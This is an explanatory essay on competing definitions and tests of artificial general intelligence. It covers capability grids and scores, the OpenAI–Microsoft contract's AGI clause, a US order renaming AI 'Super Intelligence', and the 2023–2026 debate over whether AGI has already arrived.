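Google DeepMind's 2023 classification rates systems by performance instead of learning speed. The full grid has six levels, each divided into narrow and general systems. The examples come from Morris and colleagues, who now call the fourth level "Exceptional" instead of "Virtuoso".

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
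| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
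| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None; this would be superintelligence |

To count as general at a given performance level, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and Genewein and colleagues adopted that meaning in 2026. Physical tasks add to a system's generality but aren't required, so a Competent AGI could fail the coffee test.

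The grid provides labels but no test. Morris and colleagues didn't choose the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high. They wanted a "living benchmark" that testers could keep adding tasks to. Testers could then easily show that a system had not reached a level by finding ordinary tasks it couldn't do, but showing that it had reached one would be much harder.

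The placements are rough because there is no fixed test. The grid rates DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it draws better than most people. But the grid's rule is to compare a system with people who have the skill, and drawing better than most people doesn't put someone in the top tenth of illustrators. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the grid has several levels of performance but treats generality as all or nothing. Their scale from 0 to 5 was meant to fix this.

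### The 2026 successor

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Shane Legg, proposed a way to supply the missing test. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

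Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and work out what percentage of the sample the system beats. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some things that most people can do.

Few people would beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so (½ multiplied by itself ten times). The correlations behind the *g* factor would make the real share higher. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven. A machine that matched the median person on every faculty would have a more even profile than most people.

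Burnell and colleagues have not yet scored any system this way. They found good existing tests for problem solving and world knowledge but large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and they launched a public competition to fill those gaps. They also face the harness problem. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. But testing a model without its usual tools reveals little about how it will perform in use. They propose testing the whole system and giving human participants the same tools.

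### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at them. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities based on about a century of test results. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

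| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
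| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The human standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which most people with a degree have not. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, that are in the underlying theory but left out of the score.

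The score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that proves famous conjectures can't score any higher in that subject. The ceiling is deliberate, since Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure human-level ability, but it means the total can't show how far a machine is ahead of people.

### The zero for memory

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the user has to explain everything again in each new conversation. Developers get around this by giving a model a large amount of text to work from at once, such as all the code for a program. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides the weakness, and argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that take days or weeks.

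The zero costs GPT-5 only 10 points. With perfect memory storage it would have scored 67, and a system that was perfect at everything else would score 90 without being able to remember yesterday. Whether 10 points is the right price depends on the weights, and other choices are easy to try:

| How to combine the domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten domains, 10 per cent each | 27 | 57 |
| Memory storage 20 per cent, the other nine sharing 80 | 24 | 51 |
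| Mathematics 20 per cent, the other nine sharing 80 | 28 | 62 |
| The three memory domains merged into one, giving eight domains of 12.5 per cent each | 29 | 65 |
| Geometric mean of the ten domains | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, for example, GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage. Its other nine domains add up to 57 of a possible 90 points, which scales to about 51 out of 80. The fourth row shows that equal weighting isn't neutral, because the total depends on how the domains are divided. Three of the ten concern memory, so memory counts for 30 per cent of the total. Merging those three into one adds eight points to GPT-5's score without any change in what it can do.

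*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the simple average because strengths can make up for failures. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. But this gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, although GPT-5 was much more capable.

### Objections and replies

Averages hide gaps, as the amnesia example shows. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, call their weights one of many reasonable choices, and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. Anyone who reads all ten scores can see the gaps, but headlines tend to quote the total. Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not calculating a total.

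The objection that tests designed for people may not work on machines is harder to answer. A short memory test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to go together, but a machine's may not. GPT-4 got full marks for remembering and rearranging short lists of text, and zero for reasoning. Morris and colleagues had warned in 2023 that researchers would need to check whether each human test measured the same ability in a machine.

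Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only example of general intelligence, so they have nothing else to copy. They also test many narrow abilities separately, so they don't have to assume that a machine with one has the others. This is a good defence of the profile, but it doesn't show that a machine with 100 points could do what an educated adult can do in ordinary life, because no such machine exists to check. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to establish how the ten faculties on their own list relate to real work.

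Tests also become training targets. Developers may train a model on a test's questions or on thousands of similar ones, and its score then rises faster than its ability. Sarma and colleagues found that leading tests often stop being useful within two years. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 in less than six months, though it is unclear from the scores alone how much of the gain came from training on similar games.

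ARC Prize and Burnell and colleagues both rely on secret questions, which stop a model from memorising the answers but don't stop developers from training it on the same type of puzzle. Hendrycks and colleagues instead describe tasks in general terms and let testers choose or reword the questions. Developers can't train a model on questions that nobody has written yet, but two testers may give the same model different scores, which makes results harder to compare than those from a fixed test. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this drawback.

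### The artificial scientist

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett offered a rival definition in 2025. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources, and AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that could decide what is worth finding out, plan and carry out experiments, and learn from the results. Like Chollet, he considers how much data a system needs, but he also considers how much energy it uses.

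The human comparison is with a working scientist, a much higher standard than the employee in Nilsson's test or the person making coffee in Wozniak's. It would exclude systems that know a great deal but can't investigate anything for themselves. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this ability, since players have to experiment to discover the rules, but each game is designed to have a solution. A scientist often has to find the question as well, and may spend years on one that has no answer.

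Bennett's definition would also exclude most people, who have never planned an experiment, unless it means that the system could learn to plan one. It includes no tasks or pass mark, so two people who accepted it could still disagree about whether a particular machine was an AGI.

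## Definitions written for companies, contracts and governments

Researchers can publish a definition of AGI without a threshold, as Bennett did, and let others argue about where to set one. It is harder to leave the threshold out of a contract, where a lot of money may depend on whether a machine qualifies, or a law, where people need to know which machines the rules cover. Companies and governments have written definitions for these purposes, and they often had a stake in which machines qualified.

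### The Charter definition, phrase by phrase

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each phrase can be read in a way that makes the definition easier or harder to meet.

| Phrase | Easier to satisfy | Harder to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly autonomous" | Finishes an assigned task without help | Runs a project for months and decides what to do next |
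| "Outperform humans" | Does acceptable work more cheaply than an average worker | Does better work than the best specialists |
| "Most economically valuable work" | Over half of desk work, measured by wages | Over half of all paid jobs, including physical ones |

Choosing one reading of each phrase gives eight different definitions, and a machine could satisfy some of them years before the others.

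Autonomy is a matter of degree. A self-driving taxi handles the traffic by itself, but the passenger chooses the destination. The word "highly" in OpenAI's definition suggests that the company wanted more autonomy than this, but the definition doesn't specify how much more.

"Outperform" could refer to quality or to value for money. A program that drafts contracts slightly worse than a lawyer does, at a hundredth of the price, outperforms the lawyer only in the second sense, yet many clients would choose it. Grace and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their survey by asking when machines would do tasks both better and more cheaply. The comparison also changes if the human can use AI. A machine might outperform every accountant who works alone but do worse than an accountant who uses the same machine.

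Whether machines outperform people at "most" work depends on how work is measured. An economy might have 40 desk workers who earn $90,000 each and 60 manual workers who earn $40,000 each. If machines outperformed people at all the desk work and none of the manual work, they would be better at 60 per cent of the work measured by wages, but only 40 per cent measured by number of workers. They would meet the definition only if work were measured by wages.

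The definition also needs to specify a date, because the work people pay for changes. Most Americans in 1800 worked on farms, and machinery now does most of what they did. Tractors are not considered AGI, partly because they need drivers, but even driverless tractors would only have taken over the work of 1800. If "most work" means whatever people are still paid to do, each success at automation removes some of that work, so the standard for AGI keeps changing.

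The Charter definition does not require consciousness or the ability to learn, and it does not clearly require a general machine. Because OpenAI wrote "systems", a thousand specialised programs might satisfy it together, which was also a weakness of Nilsson's employment test. The definition also leaves unclear whether the systems must actually be doing the work. Aguilera Briones finds that, without evidence that machines are replacing workers, it is unclear whether current systems meet economic definitions of this kind. Such evidence could appear long after machines become able to do the work, since regulation, cost or habit can keep employers from using them.

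OpenAI has not always used the same wording. *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 post by two of the company's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, refers to "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous" ones. A dishwasher is automated, but few people would call it highly autonomous. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. A machine that answered any question brilliantly but never acted without being asked might meet that description but not the Charter's, while a fleet of specialised robots might meet the Charter's but not this one.

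From the start, journalists treated the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, which concerns work, as if it meant machines smarter than people. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the definition and explained that OpenAI "wants to make machines smarter than people". That was a reasonable guess about the company's ambition, but not what the definition said.

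### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI needed large amounts of money for computing, and in 2019 Microsoft became its main partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) uses the companies' public statements to trace what happened next. The deal used AGI to limit what Microsoft was buying, so both companies had a financial reason to care whether AGI had arrived.

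| Date | Test for AGI | What passing the test would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The Charter definition, as far as outsiders knew | Microsoft's licence covered "pre-AGI" technology, so it would not have extended to an AGI |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft would have lost rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel verifies it | The end of Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods |
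| February 2026 | The same as before | The same as before |
| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. It later explained that its board would decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft was therefore helping to pay for research but might not be allowed to use its most valuable result. That depended on a decision by OpenAI, which would benefit from withholding the technology.

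Accounts of the clause differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Willison describes it as cancelling Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report from 2026, describes the clause as ending the exclusive deal. The phrase "pre-AGI" suggests a third possibility, that Microsoft would have kept the older models and missed out only on the new one.

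The technology news site The Information revealed the profit threshold in December 2024, when it reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The figure made commercial sense because OpenAI had capped those investors' returns, and Microsoft would not lose the technology until OpenAI could pay them in full.

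The profit threshold makes much less sense as a measure of intelligence, because profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a machine can do. Suppose a model brings in $30 billion a year and costs $20 billion a year to run, so it would reach a total profit of $100 billion in ten years. If a rival then gives away an equally good model, and OpenAI has to halve its price to keep its customers, revenue falls to $15 billion and OpenAI loses $5 billion a year. At that rate the model would never qualify as AGI, even though its abilities had not changed.

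Narrow products can also make large profits. Microsoft itself earned more than $100 billion in its 2025 financial year, largely from office software and cloud computing. And a general machine would earn nothing if its owners used it only for research or gave it away.

The threshold has some merit. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a test, but they can't fake customers so easily. A machine that outperformed people at most paid work would probably make a lot of money, so profit is a proxy for ability, though a loose one. The wording also weakened the threshold's main advantage, because the reported threshold was the *ability* to generate profits, which has to be forecast, whereas accountants can check profits a company has already earned.

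### From a panel of experts to fixed dates

The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, but didn't name the experts or give the criteria they would use. The panel could reject a false declaration, but it couldn't act until OpenAI made one.

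OpenAI would have had a strong reason to declare that it had achieved AGI. It was paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, and verification of that claim would have ended the payments. It would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service, Azure.

But the new terms made the consequences less drastic for Microsoft. It would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also try to build AGI itself, but the agreement limited the computing power it could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared.

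On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that they had not changed the contractual definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it. The statement did not include the definition, so the public still couldn't tell whether the $100 billion figure applied.

Two months later, the partnership's terms no longer included the test. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, the company's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of analysts, both took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. In September, while welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the term no longer triggered anything in a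 contract.

The companies replaced their test for AGI with dates, such as the end of 2030, which are easy to verify, so they never had to find out whether the test worked. Two rich companies with excellent lawyers had tried for almost seven years to make payments and rights depend on AGI, and their final agreement avoids the question. This is good evidence that AGI makes a poor contractual trigger, but weaker evidence that the word has no meaning, since the companies also wanted different things from it.

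### What other leaders call it

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called AGI an imprecise term with too much science fiction attached to it. The system he described would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks, and could run as millions of copies. He summarized it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

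The phrase is vaguer than the one it replaces, so its meaning depends entirely on the description. It also isn't new. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, was OpenAI's strategy and communications director when the Charter came out. That same month, Clark (2018) told a committee of the US Congress that OpenAI's goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits all of humanity. The Charter uses "artificial general intelligence" instead.

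Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta would try to build AGI, and said in the same interview that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. A company can pursue a goal without a neat definition, as medical researchers do when they try to improve people's health, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the company has succeeded.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term, partly because people define it in different ways. Aguilera Briones points out that the company has kept raising money on the promise of building AGI. Siegler (2026), a critic, used the harsher phrase "marketing term" in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* to sum up what Brockman's remarks implied about AGI, and thought OpenAI was largely to blame for how loaded the term had become.

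### The "Super Intelligence" order

The US government has gone furthest in changing the vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a further instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms wherever the order applies.

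Trump had suggested the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" got 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

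The order justifies the change partly by history, stating that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term "artificial intelligence" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That is hard to reconcile with the Dartmouth conjecture of 1955, which already covered every feature of intelligence. "Artificial" also needn't mean fake, since artificial light is real light that people have made.

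The new name covers the same systems as the old one. The order takes its definition from the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal AI policy, which describe a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. A spam filter predicts which messages are junk, and a streaming service recommends films, so both count as Super Intelligence under the order. Neither is close to superintelligence in Good's or Bostrom's sense.

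*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order does not change the wording of existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants. But it gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days (until 28 November) to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to the definition of AI. If Congress adopted a definition that covered different machines, the order would have led to a change in the law as well as in terminology.

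For now, people use nearly identical words for very different things. In the week that Giella's article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, by which he meant machines far beyond human ability. Under the order's definition, his proposal would outlaw spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it, so the abbreviation would have different meanings in Congress and the agencies.

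California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Giella found both terms on federal websites. In one announcement, the Energy Department promised to advance "Super Intelligence for science" and listed 12 projects, half of them with "AI" in their names. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey warns companies that they will have to manage two vocabularies. The terms may refer to the same systems in some settings, but not in every legal setting.

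### The case for dropping the term

Some critics want people to stop using "AGI", or at least to stop treating it as a goal. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the term is vague in ways that suit the people who use it. They see it as an attempt to inspire the awe that "AI" inspired before overuse in marketing weakened it. They say the promise of AGI also helps companies and politicians avoid present problems. They cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said people needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also link such promises to a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives had passed and the Senate later removed.

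Their doubt that chatbots could do science has turned out to be mistaken. They described chatbots as proficient only at predicting words. Developers do train language models to predict words, but models of this kind have since proved important conjectures. Their argument about accountability doesn't depend on what the models can do. An official who puts off cutting emissions because they expect a future machine to deal with the problem is gambling, even if the machine turns out to be very capable.

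In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the more limited proposal that researchers give up AGI as the field's guiding aim. They argue that talk of a common goal creates an illusion of consensus and makes choices about values look like technical questions. They say it also lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for, on the grounds that a general system will be good for everything. They recommend pursuing several specific goals at once, chosen with the help of more disciplines and communities.

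This argument is persuasive when applied to research plans. Unlike a team that wants to detect cancer earlier, a team that wants AGI often can't say what success would look like. But some researchers are interested in generality itself, as the founders of AGI research were, and a list of separate goals would leave out their subject.

Will Douglas Heaven went further in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2025, comparing belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He argued that both ideas are flexible enough to survive any disappointment, and that believers can always say the great event is still coming. The comparison fits some predictions well, particularly those made without defining AGI, but it doesn't fit forecasts that state what a machine must do and by when, because those can fail, as Simon's did.

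### The reply

Defenders of the term can argue that a vague word may still be useful. No one can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet some men clearly are and others clearly aren't. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a region whose borders blur only as one gets near. In 1997 nearly everyone could agree that Deep Blue was outside it. People now disagree about language models because these are close enough to the border for its exact position to matter. On this view, the disagreement is partly a sign of progress, and it would be odd to abandon the term just as AI systems approach what it describes.

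The comparison works if the rival definitions roughly describe the same thing. Aguilera Briones thinks they don't, because they measure different quantities. He likens AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, terms from politics, art and morality that people use to judge things as well as to describe them. Disputes over such terms persist because people value different things. Both views are partly right. The definitions overlap a good deal, since they all classify Deep Blue the same way and would do the same for a machine that could learn and do everything people can, but they differ on many of the systems in between.

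Dropping the word might not achieve much, either. In several of Hanna and Bender's own examples, people promised wonders from "AI", as when Newsom suggested it could help with homelessness and traffic. The executive order shows how easily a government can replace a dull name with a grander one. People would soon have the same arguments about "powerful AI" if investors' money or a legal duty depended on the term.

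The vagueness of "AGI" is a problem mainly for people who have to decide exactly what counts. Researchers can use the term for the general direction of their work, but a contract or a law works better with criteria that people can check, such as dates, specific abilities or sums of money. These criteria need to suit the purpose of the contract or law and should not be presented as a measure of intelligence, as the $100 billion threshold was.

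When someone proposes a definition for public use, Aguilera Briones suggests asking who wrote it, who gains from it, who decides whether a machine meets it, who outside can check that decision, and who may change the rules. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would have declared AGI and, if the panel agreed, saved a fifth of its revenue. The panel provided some outside checking, but its members were unnamed and its criteria unpublished. The two companies could change the rules by mutual agreement, and did so six months later.

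## Whether AGI has already arrived

People had been announcing AGI, or the beginnings of it, for more than three years when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026. In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, which they considered an early, incomplete version of AGI. That November, Morris and colleagues cited both that paper and a bolder claim that language models were already AGIs. Supporters and critics of these claims agree about much of what the models can do. They disagree about whether the models are AGIs largely because they expect different things of an AGI.

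### The case made in 2023

The bolder claim came from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is the Google vice president who separates generality from level of intelligence, and Peter Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford. Their case rests on four premises:

1. A narrow system does only the tasks that its engineers chose and trained it for, however many there are.
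2. A general system can also do tasks that its engineers never thought of.
3. Language models can pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the user's request, without further training.
4. They therefore perform competently at almost any information task that people can state in words and score.

It follows that the models are general, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider the most important part of AGI. To illustrate the third premise, they made up the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". A model can look for such pairs even though nobody trained it to.

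Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted that the models of 2023 invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but compared them to ENIAC, which is recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer although today's machines are far faster and more reliable than it was in 1945. Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of models only "Emerging AGI", because the models were little better than an unskilled person at most tasks. The two groups agree about breadth and differ mainly over how much skill AGI also requires.

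Some critics, including Gary Marcus, thought that general intelligence needs explicit symbols and rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answered that if this is a prediction that language models will fail at some task, testing them will settle it. If it means that a machine must work in a certain way to count as AGI, they rejected it, because they thought passing a good enough test should be sufficient. Block's imaginary look-up machine is a counterexample to their view if "intelligence" means thinking, but not if AGI is only a matter of what a machine can do.

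Marcus (2023) replied within weeks in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He began with Minsky's supposed belief that computer vision could be solved in a summer, a version of the Summer Vision Project legend. Past failures are a reason to distrust forecasts, but they have little bearing on a claim about models that anyone could already try.

### The case made in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. They are two philosophers, a machine learning researcher and a linguist, and their comment appeared in *Nature* in February. Their reasoning goes as follows:

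1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No individual knows everything, avoids all mistakes or can do every task, so general intelligence doesn't require any of this.
3. People judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and they should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models hold conversations, perform at gold-medal level in olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields, which is more than anyone asks of most people.
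5. By that standard, the models have general intelligence.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they sorted the evidence into three tiers. They thought the models had passed the first two, ordinary conversation and expert problem-solving. They didn't require the third, revolutionary scientific discovery, because few people reach it.

The philosophy blog Daily Nous quotes several of their replies to objections in its post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and readers responded in the comments.

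| Objection to calling the models intelligent | Reply by Chen and colleagues | Answer from readers |
|---|---|---|
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Hawking had a body and acted on his own goals |
| They don't set their own goals | An oracle that answered correctly only when asked would still be intelligent | Being *generally* intelligent may require forming new goals in new situations |
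| They need far too much data | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one | Children learn language from so little that they must be doing something different |
| They make things up | People have false memories and state them confidently | A human expert can usually say where their knowledge is weak |

The reply about chess works if intelligence means how well a system performs, but not under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. By that definition, the chess master who took longer to learn is the less intelligent of the two at chess.

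The philosopher Daniel Story found a problem with Chen and colleagues' reply about bodies. They say that requiring a body is biased towards humans, but they use a common definition of general intelligence that already makes humans the standard: the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They could avoid the problem by explicitly excluding physical skills, as Morris and colleagues did. The definition is also unclear about whether "a human" means one person or all of humanity, and no individual can do almost everything that people can do collectively.

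The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the third premise. He wrote that shoppers can recognise fruit by its appearance, but not if they know that manufacturers have been working hard to make convincing imitations. Similarly, good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a machine built to produce them. This is a fair point about conversation, where a machine can do well by imitating people, but it has less force when a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved, because there was no human proof to imitate. Maudlin would still say that output alone can't establish intelligence, as Block's machine shows.

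*No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026) separates what intelligence is from how to detect it. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A reader who accepts the modest claim that language models have broad abilities may then seem to have accepted everything people associate with "AGI".

### Brockman and Huang on Astra

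OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler quotes Brockman at the press briefing calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

He was more tentative in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't happened that way. He expected OpenAI to "cross most people's AGI threshold" with either the previous model, Astra or the one after it.

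The AGI Society also quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". It links to the Stratechery interview, but the sentence isn't in the transcript. He may have said it at the briefing, since The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he told journalists he thought the company was there. It also says he was using the Charter's definition, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. But the Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and Brockman mentions neither version in his quoted remarks.

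Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without qualification. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X on 6 September, congratulating OpenAI. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the Texas data centre, who had called the site's town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

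Huang had already declared AGI in March of that year. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him an unusual test for AGI, whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang said AGI had been achieved. TechSpot reports that on an earnings call before the second declaration, he called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. "AGI for certain tasks" is close to a contradiction, because a system that can do only certain tasks is narrow.

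Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The consultancy Forrester, which quotes both remarks in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, thought Huang's post sounded like marketing but agreed with his conclusion. ARC Prize, whose games gave Astra its most striking score, said it was not claiming AGI. Huang's financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but nobody could check it without a definition.

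### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had already proposed.

The results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Such scores don't show whether a model is better or worse than people unless people have done the same tasks. The comparison for Turing's game relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra also had no direct results on some other abilities that researchers have proposed testing.

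Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society argues that abilities spread across several systems don't all belong to one of them. By that reasoning, formalizing the proof counts as one of Astra's abilities, but discovering it does not.

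### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

- **Four for ordinary adults:** follow a new film and explain its characters and plot; do the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
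- **Two for experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- **Four for the most proficient people:** write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays that could win an Oscar; make scientific discoveries that could win a Nobel Prize; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

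If AI systems can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide. Developers may adapt a system to each task at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. The list leaves out physical tasks, such as working in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Marcus had proposed earlier.

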